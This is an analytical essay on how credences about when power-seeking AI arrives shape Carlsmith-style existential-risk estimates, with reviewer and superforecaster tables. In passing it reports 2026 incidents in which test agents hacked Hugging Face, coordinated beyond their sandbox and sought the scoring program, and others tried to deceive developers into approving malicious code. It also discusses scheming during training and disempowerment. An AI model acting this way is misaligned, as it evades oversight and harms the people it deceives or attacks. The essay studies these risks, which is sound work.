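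Some arguments deliberately leave the date vague. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) adapts Carlsmith's argument, with the premise that the relevant systems will be developed "in the not-too-distant future". An appendix matches this premise to Carlsmith's "By 2070".

Hadshar's phrase is less precise than Carlsmith's date and also covers less of the argument. The date applies to all six of Carlsmith's premises, while the phrase applies only to the development of sufficiently capable systems. Hadshar's claims that some systems will acquire misaligned goals, seek power and disempower humanity have no deadline. Her version is therefore closer to the Future Fund's question than to Carlsmith's, because it limits when the systems arrive but not when the harm follows.

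This suits Hadshar's review, which examines evidence for misalignment and power-seeking but not timelines. She concludes that the evidence is concerning but inconclusive, and that nobody can be very confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist. An example of an AI system exploiting a badly specified goal supports that conclusion equally well whether powerful AI arrives in 2040 or 2090. Hadshar doesn't need a value for p because she doesn't multiply probabilities.

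Anyone who wants a number has to decide when the "not-too-distant future" ends. In the invented example, p is 30% if it ends in 2040, 65% if it ends in 2070 and 80% if it ends in 2100. Two readers could accept Hadshar's premise as probable but give different totals because they have different years in mind. They might not notice, because they agree on the wording.

A vague date also makes it harder to count years without powerful AI as evidence against the premise. Carlsmith's first premise is false if APS systems have not become feasible by the end of 2070. But the period meant by "the not-too-distant future" depends on when the phrase is read, so someone could repeat the claim unchanged in 2071.

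Removing the date need not cause this problem. With no cutoff, the total in the example starts at 7.0%. If 2070 passes without arrival, the chance that the systems ever arrive falls from 80% to 43%, because 20 of the remaining 35 percentage points are the probability that they never do. The eventual risk falls to 2.6%. To make that update, the forecaster still needs a probability for each possible period of arrival, even though her conclusion doesn't mention a date.

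An undated conclusion avoids an arbitrary line between a catastrophe in 2070 and one in 2071. It also avoids making AI that arrives late look safe just because the estimate leaves out everything after the cutoff year. The drawback is that nobody can show the forecast to be too high by waiting, since the catastrophe might still come.

Many conclusions about AI risk do not depend on when powerful AI arrives. One is that building a certain kind of system without reliable control over its goals would be dangerous. Another is that people should not deploy such a system until they have good evidence that it is safe. Both apply if someone builds such a system, whatever the year.

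Other conclusions do require a date. Carlsmith's claim that many people now alive may live to see humanity disempowered depends on when the catastrophe happens, so an undated argument cannot support it. A claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons also needs a date, because it can be false for the period to 2030 and true for the period to 2050, as the superforecasters' extinction forecasts show. Someone deciding whether alignment research is urgent needs to know when powerful AI will arrive more than when a catastrophe would happen, because the time to prepare may run out when the systems arrive, even if the harm follows decades later.

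## How far reviewers' timing credences explain their risk figures

The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report and put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 2%. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of becoming feasible by then, while the engineer gave them 90%. Although their totals match, Wallace's estimates therefore imply a much higher risk than the engineer's if APS systems become feasible by 2070.

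Open Philanthropy asked a range of people for reviews and published twelve. It asked reviewers for their credence in each of the six premises, and then for the overall probability that all six come true by 2070. The overall answers range from under 0.001% to over 77%. One natural explanation is that some reviewers expect powerful AI sooner than others. Their credences in the separate premises allow a test of this.

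### The twelve published reviews

The table lists Carlsmith and his reviewers in order of arrival credence. The "stated total" is each person's overall risk estimate. The last two columns, and the calculations below that build on them, are this reference's own arithmetic. The product is all of a person's premise credences multiplied together, and the risk given arrival, c, is the same product without the first premise.

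| Reviewer | Arrival by 2070 | Stated total | Product of premises | Risk given arrival (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 9.0% | 14% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 11% | 15% |
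| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 44% | 57% |
| Soares | 85% | over 77% | 77% | 90% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | under 0.001% | incomplete | under 0.001% |

Most stated totals match the products apart from rounding, but Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44% and he stated 65%. He raised his answer partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly to give some weight to people more pessimistic than himself. If the whole adjustment belongs in the later premises, his c is 84%.

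Three rows have gaps. Wallace gave no credence for the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so his product implicitly includes it at 100%. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise would lower Wallace's c only from 17% to 16%. Soares's figures come from his answers to the three-premise version.

Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, skipped the premise about alignment difficulty and gave only bounds for several others, so the c in that row comes from the stated total. The reviewer's answer on arrival may mean more than 0.99% rather than more than 99%, in which case c could be as high as 0.1%.

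### Who moves when arrival is divided out

Wallace's product of 1.7% is about a third of Carlsmith's 5.1%, but his c of 17% is more than twice Carlsmith's 7.9%. Among the eleven people with complete enough answers, excluding Thorstad, Wallace ranks ninth by total and fourth by c. The other ten stay in the same order.

Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel also doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but their estimates are still the lowest after the division, with c at 2.1% and 1.4%. Even if the systems were certain to arrive, neither estimate would reach half of Carlsmith's original total.

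Some reviewers gave the same credence to arrival but reached very different risk figures, so their arrival credences cannot explain the differences. Carlsmith, Nanda and Lifland all gave arrival 65%, and their products are 5.1%, 9.0% and 30%. Levinstein and Thorstad both gave it 75%, and Levinstein's product is about half a million times Thorstad's.

### Three reviewers who doubted arrival

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) called Carlsmith's 65% too high and put the probability of arrival at 25%, while noting that he was no expert. He gave a substantially higher probability to very powerful or human-level AI in general. His doubt was about strategic awareness, because he thought that kind of long-range planning would be much harder to build than a human-level language model.

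He expected APS systems to come well after other highly capable AI, when people would have more experience and better tools. He said his longer timelines were an important part of why he was optimistic about alignment. Oddly, his credence for alignment difficulty reflects little of this optimism, since he accepted Carlsmith's 40%. He explained that most of his 40% covered systems that were only subtly misaligned.

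His lower figures are for the last two premises, disempowerment (20%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%) and catastrophe (50%, compared with 95%). He argued that many other AI systems would already exist when a misaligned one appeared, and that competition would restrain it, much as countries and companies restrain one another. He added that governments could bomb its data centres or stop chip shipments. Carlsmith replied that competition among misaligned systems might not help humans, just as competition among humans leaves chimpanzees with very little power.

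Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. His lower arrival credence divides the total by 2.6, and his credences in the later premises divide it by another 3.8. He calculated the effect of timelines himself, reporting about 1.3% on Carlsmith's timelines and about 0.5% on his own.

The 1.3% figure is right only if he would keep the same later credences when expecting APS systems sooner. His reasoning suggests he might not, since he was counting on other AI systems to come first. He may also have counted some optimism twice in c, because he said his 20% for disempowerment already covered mostly catastrophic cases and then halved the result. Without the halving, c would be 4.2%, still well below Carlsmith's.

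Ben Garfinkel, answering the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, put arrival at 30% and gave no argument for it. He explained at length his 15% for alignment difficulty, and named that premise as the most important point of disagreement. It also lowers his total relative to Carlsmith's more than any other premise, by a factor of 2.7. His arrival credence lowers the total by a factor of 2.2, and the three premises after alignment difficulty together lower it by another factor of 2.2.

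He objected that a flawed system need not seek power. He imagined a system whose trainers consistently penalise violence and also penalise walking through a particular fire exit. In a new building, it might go against their wishes by using a different fire exit, yet still refuse to hurt anybody. He also thought human evolution was a poor guide, because violence often helped our ancestors to reproduce, while AI developers would almost never reward it.

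Carlsmith agreed that this approach might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism. He worried more about a system that behaves well during training because it plans to take power later. Its trainers would reward the good behaviour and so reinforce the scheming behind it. These arguments don't depend on whether the systems arrive in 2040 or 2090, although Garfinkel's doubts about planning, discussed below, may also affect his arrival credence.

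Wallace's doubts about timing and alignment are more closely linked. He suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely tied to understanding how to make an APS system, and he doubted that anyone would teach such a system its goals by anything as crude as training data. On this view, APS systems will take longer to arrive because people lack this understanding, and gaining it would also make alignment easier. He put the probability that alignment is difficult at 30%, lower than Carlsmith did. His c is high because he gave 95% to trillion-dollar damage and 75% to disempowerment if alignment proves difficult.

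### High credences for arrival with very different totals

Timelines explain little of the difference between Soares's and Carlsmith's risk estimates, although Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter lists Soares's significantly shorter timelines as the first of three substantive disagreements. Soares's total is 15 times Carlsmith's. His credence that APS systems will arrive by the given date is 85%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, which multiplies the total by 1.3. His credences in the later premises multiply it by a further 11.4.

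Timing looks more important when the same answers are used to calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The credences in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* imply a 23% chance of avoiding this catastrophe by 2070. Fifteen of those 23 points come from futures in which the systems do not arrive by then, and eight from futures in which they arrive and humanity avoids the catastrophe anyway. So late arrival accounts for nearly two thirds of the chance Soares gives to avoiding catastrophe, even though it explains little of his difference from Carlsmith.

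Kokotajlo's credence that powerful AI would arrive by the given date was only 12 percentage points higher than Carlsmith's. Kokotajlo thought humanity might not get suitable warnings from smaller accidents and would probably respond badly if it did. He considered disempowerment almost certain if a high-impact failure occurred.

Anonymous 1 gave 90% to arrival and 80% to alignment difficulty, both higher than Carlsmith, but reached a total below half of his. The reviewer's low figure was 10% for trillion-dollar damage. The reviewer expected early warnings and feedback to prevent failures on that scale, and thought developers might need better control over AI decisions before they could make systems more capable.

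Thorstad also gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did to powerful AI arriving by the given date. His total was still near zero because he gave only 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. He wanted a more positive case for instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of goals would give an AI system reason to seek power. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes a version strong enough to support the case for concern.

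### Swapping the credences

Two calculations show how much of the range would remain if the reviewers agreed on one half of the argument. The first replaces each reviewer's arrival credence with Carlsmith's 65% and keeps their own c. The second instead replaces each reviewer's c with Carlsmith's 7.9%. Both leave out Thorstad, whose total is so small that it would dominate any comparison of ratios, and Anonymous 2, who gave no complete chain.

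| Reviewer | Own product | With arrival at 65% | With c at 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 1.7% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.1% |
| Lifland | 30.0% | 30.0% | 5.1% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 36.8% | 6.1% |
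| Soares | 76.7% | 58.7% | 6.7% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 7.1% |

The highest of the reviewers' original risk estimates is 189 times the lowest. If every reviewer is given the same credence for arrival, the estimates still run from 0.9% to 59%, a ratio of 67. If they are instead given the same credences for the later premises, the estimates run from 0.8% to 7.1%, a ratio of nine. The contrast is sharper in percentage points: the range is 76 points originally, 58 with the same arrival credence, and about six with the same credences for the later premises.

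The second swap also reverses some positions. Anonymous 1 moves from the lower half of the list to the top, and Lifland, who had the third-highest product, ties with Carlsmith at 5.1%. The swap would have an even larger effect on Thorstad, whose total would rise from 0.00002% to 5.9%.

The swaps assume that a person could change either arrival or c without changing the other. Aschenbrenner's case shows why this may be wrong, as does that of Soares, who would give humanity much better odds if AGI came later. The swaps compare sets of numbers but can't predict what the reviewers would say if they changed their minds about timing.

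### Timing's share of the spread

A ratio between the highest and lowest totals depends on just two people. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, uses everyone's answers. Because the total is a product, it helps to take logarithms first, which turn multiplication into addition:

log(total) = log(p) + log(c)

Here p is the arrival credence. The variance of the log totals then has three parts:

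Var(log total) = Var(log p) + Var(log c) + 2 × Cov(log p, log c)

The last part is the covariance, which is positive when people with a higher p also tend to have a higher c. For Carlsmith and the ten reviewers in the swaps, using natural logarithms and the products of their premises, the result is:

2.69 = 0.41 + 1.75 + 0.53

Timing alone accounts for 15% of the spread and the later premises alone for 65%. The remaining 20% comes from their tendency to rise together, so it belongs to both. Splitting it equally gives timing 25% and the later premises 75%. Assigning all of it to timing would give timing 35%.

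| People and figures used | Timing's share |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith and ten reviewers, products of premises | 25% |
| The same eleven, stated totals | 23% |
| The same eleven without Wallace, products | 19% |
| The same eleven with Thorstad added, products | 1.7% |

Wallace influences the 25% the most because his arrival credence is far from everyone else's. Using stated totals instead of products makes little difference, so the mismatch between Kokotajlo's total and his product is not a serious problem here.

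Adding Thorstad greatly reduces the share of the spread that timing explains. On a logarithmic scale, his 0.00002% is much further from Garfinkel's 0.4% than Garfinkel's is from Soares's 77%. Adding him accounts for more than 80% of the spread in the enlarged group, and his low total comes entirely from the later premises. The effect would be similar with Anonymous 2, who puts arrival at 99% and has a total of 0.001%. Adding that reviewer alone would reduce timing's share from 25% to about 2%.

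The logarithmic scale is optional. A reader who regards 0.4% and 0.00002% as equally negligible has reason to exclude Thorstad, and can then say that timing explains about a quarter of the disagreement among reviewers who take the risk at least somewhat seriously. Across all twelve reviewers, the share that timing explains is much closer to zero.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment's 21 superforecasters provide a larger set of individual answers to the same six questions. The table gives their answers from September 2022, before the group discussion.

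| Forecaster | Arrival by 2070 | Stated total | Product of premises | Risk given arrival (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| AI expert 6 | 9% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.45% |
| AI expert 2 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | "Well below .5%" | incomplete | incomplete |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.50% | 2.5% |
| AI expert 8 | 35% | 0.000002% | 0.000002% | 0.000005% |
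| Non-expert 11 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.29% | 0.84% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60% | 5% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Non-expert 3 | 60% | "Less than 1%" | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Non-expert 4 | 60% | 0.4% | 0.38% | 0.63% |
| AI expert 4 | 67.5% | 5% | 0.007% | 0.01% |
| AI expert 5 | 70% | 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| AI expert 1 | 80% | 0.000009% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| AI expert 7 | 80% | 0.8% | 0.80% | 1.0% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85% | 12% | 16% | 19% |
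| AI expert 3 | 90% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| AI expert 9 | 90% | 15% | 0.41% | 0.46% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.26% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Non-expert 10 | 90% | "20% or around 0%" | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| AI expert 10 | 91.5% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.005% |

Several of the stated totals are hard to reconcile with the credences given for the premises. AI expert 9 stated 15%, about 37 times the product of their credences, and AI expert 4 stated 5%, about 700 times the product. Both totals equal the forecaster's credence in disempowerment, the fifth premise. Non-expert 10 answered "20% or around 0%", and had given 20% for the sixth premise. These forecasters may have repeated a conditional answer as if it were the overall probability, or treated some later premises as unconditional. They may also have intended the higher totals and chosen the separate credences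 badly.

AI expert 10's mismatch probably has a different cause. This forecaster answered every question twice, and multiplying the averaged answers can give a very different result from averaging the two products. Non-expert 8 left one premise blank and gave only upper limits for others. AI expert 2's zero comes from a disempowerment credence recorded as 0.0%, which may be rounded.

Nineteen forecasters gave a probability for every premise and had a product above zero. If all nineteen had given arrival a 65% probability, their risk estimates would still range from 0.000003% to 12%. If they had kept their own arrival probabilities but used Carlsmith's combined probability for the other premises (c), the range would be 0.4% to 7.2%. Differences in timing credences account for only about 0.3% of the variance in the logarithms of the products.

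As with Thorstad, a few tiny products dominate that result. Restricting the calculation to the fourteen people whose products are at least 0.01% raises timing's share to about 16%. That is close to the 19% for Carlsmith's reviewers without Wallace, although the two groups had little in common beyond the questionnaire.

The superforecasters' final medians, from May 2023, give the same impression. With Carlsmith's c, their 80% for arrival would have produced a total of 6.3% instead of their actual 1%. They also gave higher probabilities than he did to strong incentives and alignment difficulty. Their total was lower because of the last three premises, where their medians were 25%, 5% and 40%, compared with his 65%, 40% and 95%.

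### Whether a high total requires a high arrival credence

Five superforecasters stated a single total risk of 5% or more, and all five put the probability of arrival at 60% or higher. Non-expert 10, whose answer for total risk might mean 20%, did the same. Nobody who put arrival below 60% stated a total above 0.5%. Carlsmith's published reviewers show a similar pattern, since everyone with a total of 5% or more put arrival at 65% or higher.

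A high credence in arrival was clearly not sufficient for a high risk estimate. Five superforecasters put arrival at exactly 90%, and the four whose total risk estimates were unambiguous gave 0.1%, 0.2%, 7.7% and 15%. A high credence looks more like a necessary condition for a high estimate, but the evidence for that is weaker than the pattern suggests.

A reviewer who is certain that catastrophe would follow the arrival of APS systems needs an arrival credence of only 5% to reach a total of 5%. With Wallace's c of 17%, an arrival credence of 29% would be enough. The seven superforecasters who gave arrival less than 60% all had a c of 2.5% or lower. Their doubts about arrival lowered their totals, but with their later credences unchanged, those totals would have been below 5% even if the forecasters had been certain of arrival.

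Chance could also produce this pattern fairly easily. Fourteen of the 21 superforecasters put the probability of arrival at 60% or higher. If the five high totals were distributed at random among the 21, all five would fall in that group about one time in ten. The 60% threshold was also chosen after looking at the answers, which makes the pattern less surprising. Only two of the five, AI expert 3 and Non-expert 6, have premises that multiply to 5% or more. If only those two totals count as high, chance would put both in the group of fourteen 43% of the time.

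### Different readings of an APS system

Some of the disagreement about when APS systems will arrive may be about what counts as one. Half of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers questioned his definition, asked him to clarify it, or used their own.

Garfinkel wondered whether a fully automated corporation, made of thousands of separate AI programs, should count as one planning system. He thought it might be better to exclude such loose networks, which would make the arrival condition harder to satisfy. He also had a narrower idea of planning than Carlsmith. Garfinkel described planning as a process by which a system improves its behaviour using a simulation, and could not see how a simple network whose settings no longer change could do it. Carlsmith thought such a network could plan if it predicts the results of several actions and then chooses one. A forecaster with the narrower idea has some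 reason to give arrival a lower probability, though Garfinkel did not link this to his 30% estimate.

Soares, by contrast, suspected that he considered agentic planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did, and he used his own broader idea of dangerous AI, based on long and deep chains of reasoning. His 85% and Carlsmith's 65% are therefore not strictly forecasts of the same event.

Reviewers who read "arrival" more strictly can give a lower p and a higher c and still reach the same total. Some of the variation in the arrival column may therefore come from different readings of the term, not from disagreement about the risk. In those cases, setting every reviewer's p to 65% would make matching totals differ.

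### Who answered, and how the answers are related

Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and chose whom to ask, so the reviewers are not a random sample of any profession. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this form. Open Philanthropy added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, while Aschenbrenner's figures reflect his views in July 2021. Forecasts of AI changed over those two years, so differences between reviewers' figures can be partly due to when they made their estimates.

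The superforecasters are a more uniform group, since they all answered in the same month. Even so, four of the 21 declined to publish their reviews. Two of them, AI experts 3 and 4, were among the five who stated totals of 5% or more, so readers can see their totals but not their reasons.

How closely credences about timing relate to credences in the later premises is uncertain because the sample is so small. Among Carlsmith and the ten reviewers, the correlation between log p and log c is 0.31, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Leaving out one reviewer, Wallace, raises it to 0.65, which would suggest a fairly close connection.

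A positive correlation could have several causes. Early arrival leaves less time for alignment research, so believing that AI will arrive early could directly raise c. A person's general view of how powerful AI can become might raise both. People might also adopt a whole outlook from colleagues they trust. The variance calculation can't distinguish these explanations, so it has to divide the shared 20% by convention.

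It also measures timing only by the probability of arrival by 2070, which doesn't show when in that period the systems would arrive. Kokotajlo's median arrival date was 2030, and he gave 77% for arrival by 2070. If both answers refer to the same systems, he placed 50 points of probability on the years to 2030 and only 27 on the next forty. His 77% is close to Levinstein's 75%, but Levinstein might have placed most of that probability decades later. Any effect Kokotajlo's early dates had on his views about alignment or disempowerment is included in his 57% for c, so the calculation attributes it to the later premises.

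## The estimate when arrival looks early or already achieved

In 2021 the arrival premise was a forecast about the next half-century, but by late 2026 it may already be true. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in September 2026 that AI models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman's company sells these models, and his remark is not a test result. But Carlsmith's premise requires only that people can afford to build systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and that plan with an understanding of what power would do for them, not that AI be superhuman at everything.

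### Current systems and the three APS properties

Agentic planning is the easiest property to find in current systems. Carlsmith requires only that we can predict a system's behaviour well by assuming that it chooses actions for their expected results. The system doesn't need to plan all the time or have goals before someone gives it a task, and a group of simpler programs can count as one planner.

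An incident in July 2026 seems to meet this standard. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can act on their own, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. This much coordination would be hard to explain without assuming that the agents were planning.

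Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Language models can discuss what would happen if they had more computing power or resisted being switched off, but Carlsmith also requires a system to use that knowledge when it makes plans. The agents gained access to a company's systems, and METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Using access as a means to another goal is the kind of reasoning that strategic awareness makes possible. TechSpot (2026) mentions two other incidents: agents took over a German wiki, and agents tried to deceive real developers into approving malicious code. The attempted deception suggests some grasp of how people would react. None of these incidents shows that the agents understood the effects of having power over people about as well as a human does.

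The main dispute is about advanced capability. METR measures a model's software skills by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. At 50% success, the length was at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), though METR warns that its tasks cannot measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

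Someone who thinks APS systems are already feasible can point out that Carlsmith requires only "some set of tasks", and that hacking is on his list. The agents broke into a real company, and a developer can run hundreds of copies at once. Newer models have also appeared since METR tested Mythos. Systems that people already use are presumably affordable enough to meet the cost requirement.

A critic can reply that these results do not compare AI with the best humans. An expert can also finish a three-hour task, and human hackers have broken into many companies. The results do not show near-complete automation either, which Carlsmith also requires. A model that fails one three-hour task in five still needs someone to check its work, and the large gap between its 50% and 80% results shows how much reliability matters. Software is also a narrow field compared with running a business or a military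 campaign.

The standard for advanced capability can change. Carlsmith defines such capability by the tasks that bring significant power "in today's world", and warns that these tasks can change dramatically with technology and society. A system that hacked better than any human would have been very powerful in 2021, but the same skill may bring less power now if most companies use similar systems to defend themselves.

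The fact that nobody has yet lost control of the world to AI is little evidence about whether the premise is true. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the risk from current models is low, but they could still meet Carlsmith's threshold, which deliberately includes systems that might be fairly harmless. Familiarity can also mislead people. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes the temptation to decide that a feat people long expected to be frightening can't have been the one to fear, because it has now happened and ordinary life goes on.

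Current systems clearly plan, and they probably have some strategic awareness. It is debatable whether they beat the best humans at any task that brings power, and do so reliably enough to automate it. A reader who thinks they don't must still estimate how likely AI systems are to reach that level in the 44 years before the cutoff.

### What current forecasts add

Most published forecasts are about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using "AGI" to mean a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system exists.

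Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, we can multiply them to remove the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100:

| By the year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
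|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Spreading the last 20 points evenly over the years after 2065 gives AGI about a 63% chance by 2070. This is almost the same as Carlsmith's 65%, but for a broader kind of AI. A forecaster with this estimate could easily be 95% sure that APS systems will be feasible by then.

However, meeting one definition does not guarantee meeting the other. A system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional at everything without beating the best human at anything. A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, which is closer to Carlsmith's standard than the main text's 90th percentile is.

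The panel's forecasts for METR's results give some reason to suspect that its dates are too late. When the survey opened, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success took 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed. The experts expected eight hours by 2030 and the superforecasters by 2028, though getting there from Mythos's level would take fewer than one and a half doublings. But one fast jump does not establish a trend, and progress on longer software tasks may be weak evidence about other occupations.

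The panel also expects AI to have large effects fairly soon. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact would at least match that of agriculture. Their average expected level on a ten-point scale of technological importance had risen only slightly since summer 2025, from 7.86 to 8.06.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect their milestones much sooner. In July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for the first "general AI system", which has to pass harder tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In 2021, Carlsmith quoted a median of 2038 for the weaker question. That median had already moved to 2027 by September 2023, so progress since then has not brought the date any closer. Someone who accepts both of the July 2026 dates would probably put the probability for 2070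 far above 65%, although neither median gives that probability.

### Certain arrival, with and without certain incentives

The simplest update replaces Carlsmith's 65% with 100% and leaves the rest alone, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%.

But people usually learn that a system is feasible because someone has built it. A company that pays to build APS systems has presumably found a reason to do so, so this is also evidence for the second premise, that there are strong incentives to build them. Setting both premises to 100% gives:

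1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

The second step raises the estimate less than the first, because Carlsmith had already given the incentives premise a probability of 80%. His remaining doubt was mostly that specialised tools might do the work just as well. If companies widely sell and use agents that plan, most of this doubt disappears.

A single APS system in a laboratory would be weaker evidence of incentives, because researchers sometimes build things out of curiosity, and Carlsmith's premise covers incentives to deploy the systems as well as to build them. Strategic awareness might also appear as a by-product of training a sophisticated system, even if no customer asked for it. A cautious reader could put the incentives premise at 95%, which gives an overall risk estimate of 9.4%.

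A reader who is unsure whether APS systems are already feasible can combine the two updates. Suppose she puts the chance that they are at 50%, and that if they are not, she gives them a 90% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. Her p is then 95%. If she sets incentives to 100% only for the case in which the systems already exist, her total is:

0.50 × 9.9% + 0.50 × 0.90 × 7.9% = 8.5%

The table repeats the calculation for other credences.

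| Chance that APS systems already exist | Arrival by 2070 (p) | Total with incentives at 80% | Total with incentives at 100% if they exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 98% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 7.9% | 9.9% |

If arrival by 2070 already seems very likely, deciding whether the systems exist today hardly changes p, the probability of arrival by then. Two people who disagree about whether current agents count as APS systems could still have total risk estimates within about two percentage points of each other. Their disagreement has more effect on how long they think humanity has left to prepare.

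Both 7.9% and 9.9% also rely on Carlsmith's 2021 credences for the later premises, which had to cover every arrival date up to 2070. Arrival in 2026 needs its own credences, and these could change the estimate, as early arrival raised it to 12% in the invented three-period example.

### Reassessing the later premises

To estimate the risk given early arrival, a reader has to judge each premise again, because no formula gives the right credences. For three of the remaining four premises, there are reasons to raise the credence and reasons to lower it.

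Having less time to work on alignment raises the credence that it will be difficult. In 2021 Carlsmith took some comfort from the fifty years researchers would have, but arrival in 2026 would have given them only five. In November 2025 he wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the best available plan is either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. Those systems might make mistakes or work against their users, and people would find their output increasingly hard to check. Thinking the plan through in detail had made him more pessimistic.

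The incidents of 2026 also support a higher credence, because they show agents behaving in ways their developers did not intend. But current systems provide some reassurance. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every person tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. He argues that a system trained on a vast amount of human writing is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions as badly as the simple systems in many examples of misaligned AI.

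This is useful evidence against one old worry, that AI would take a badly worded goal literally. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during hours of unsupervised work, and Thorstad accepts that a misaligned system might have reason to hide its goals. He adds that a slight misalignment, such as valuing green tea a little too much, is very different from a willingness to disempower humanity. The attack on Hugging Face was much more serious than that example, but it does not show such a willingness either. A reader could reasonably assign a higher probability to premise 3 because of the attack and leave the probability of the disempowerment premise unchanged.

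The credence for a trillion dollars of damage should rise because early arrival leaves 44 years in which it could happen. Carlsmith adds in a 2025 essay that developers are working under unprecedented commercial and geopolitical pressure, which makes them more likely to deploy flawed systems. Smaller accidents may lower the credence. Carlsmith expected them to serve as warnings, and governments and companies might prevent larger accidents by responding well to the incidents of 2026. A weak response should raise the credence further, because it would show that warnings do not help much.

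Early systems that barely satisfy the APS definition would be less able to disempower everyone than later ones, and they would find fewer automated factories and weapons to take over. This lowers the chance of disempowerment soon after arrival more than the chance by 2070, because by then AI would have had decades to improve and people would have had decades to automate their infrastructure. Carlsmith also expected many other AI systems to exist alongside APS systems and perhaps help to contain them. How well they could do that depends on whether defences improve as quickly as APS systems do.

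The probability of the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, should barely change. Whether humanity's permanent loss of control would destroy most of the value of its future depends little on the year it happens.

These judgements can change the total a lot. Suppose two readers both set arrival and incentives to 100%. The first thinks there is little time left and raises alignment difficulty to 60%, major damage to 75% and disempowerment to 50%. The second thinks current systems understand instructions well and expects people to heed the warnings, so she lowers the same three credences to 25%, 40% and 30%. With the last premise at 95%, their totals are 21% and 2.9%. That gap is much larger than the one between 7.9% and 9.9%, and the second reader's total is below Carlsmith's original 5.1% even though she is certain that the systems have arrived.

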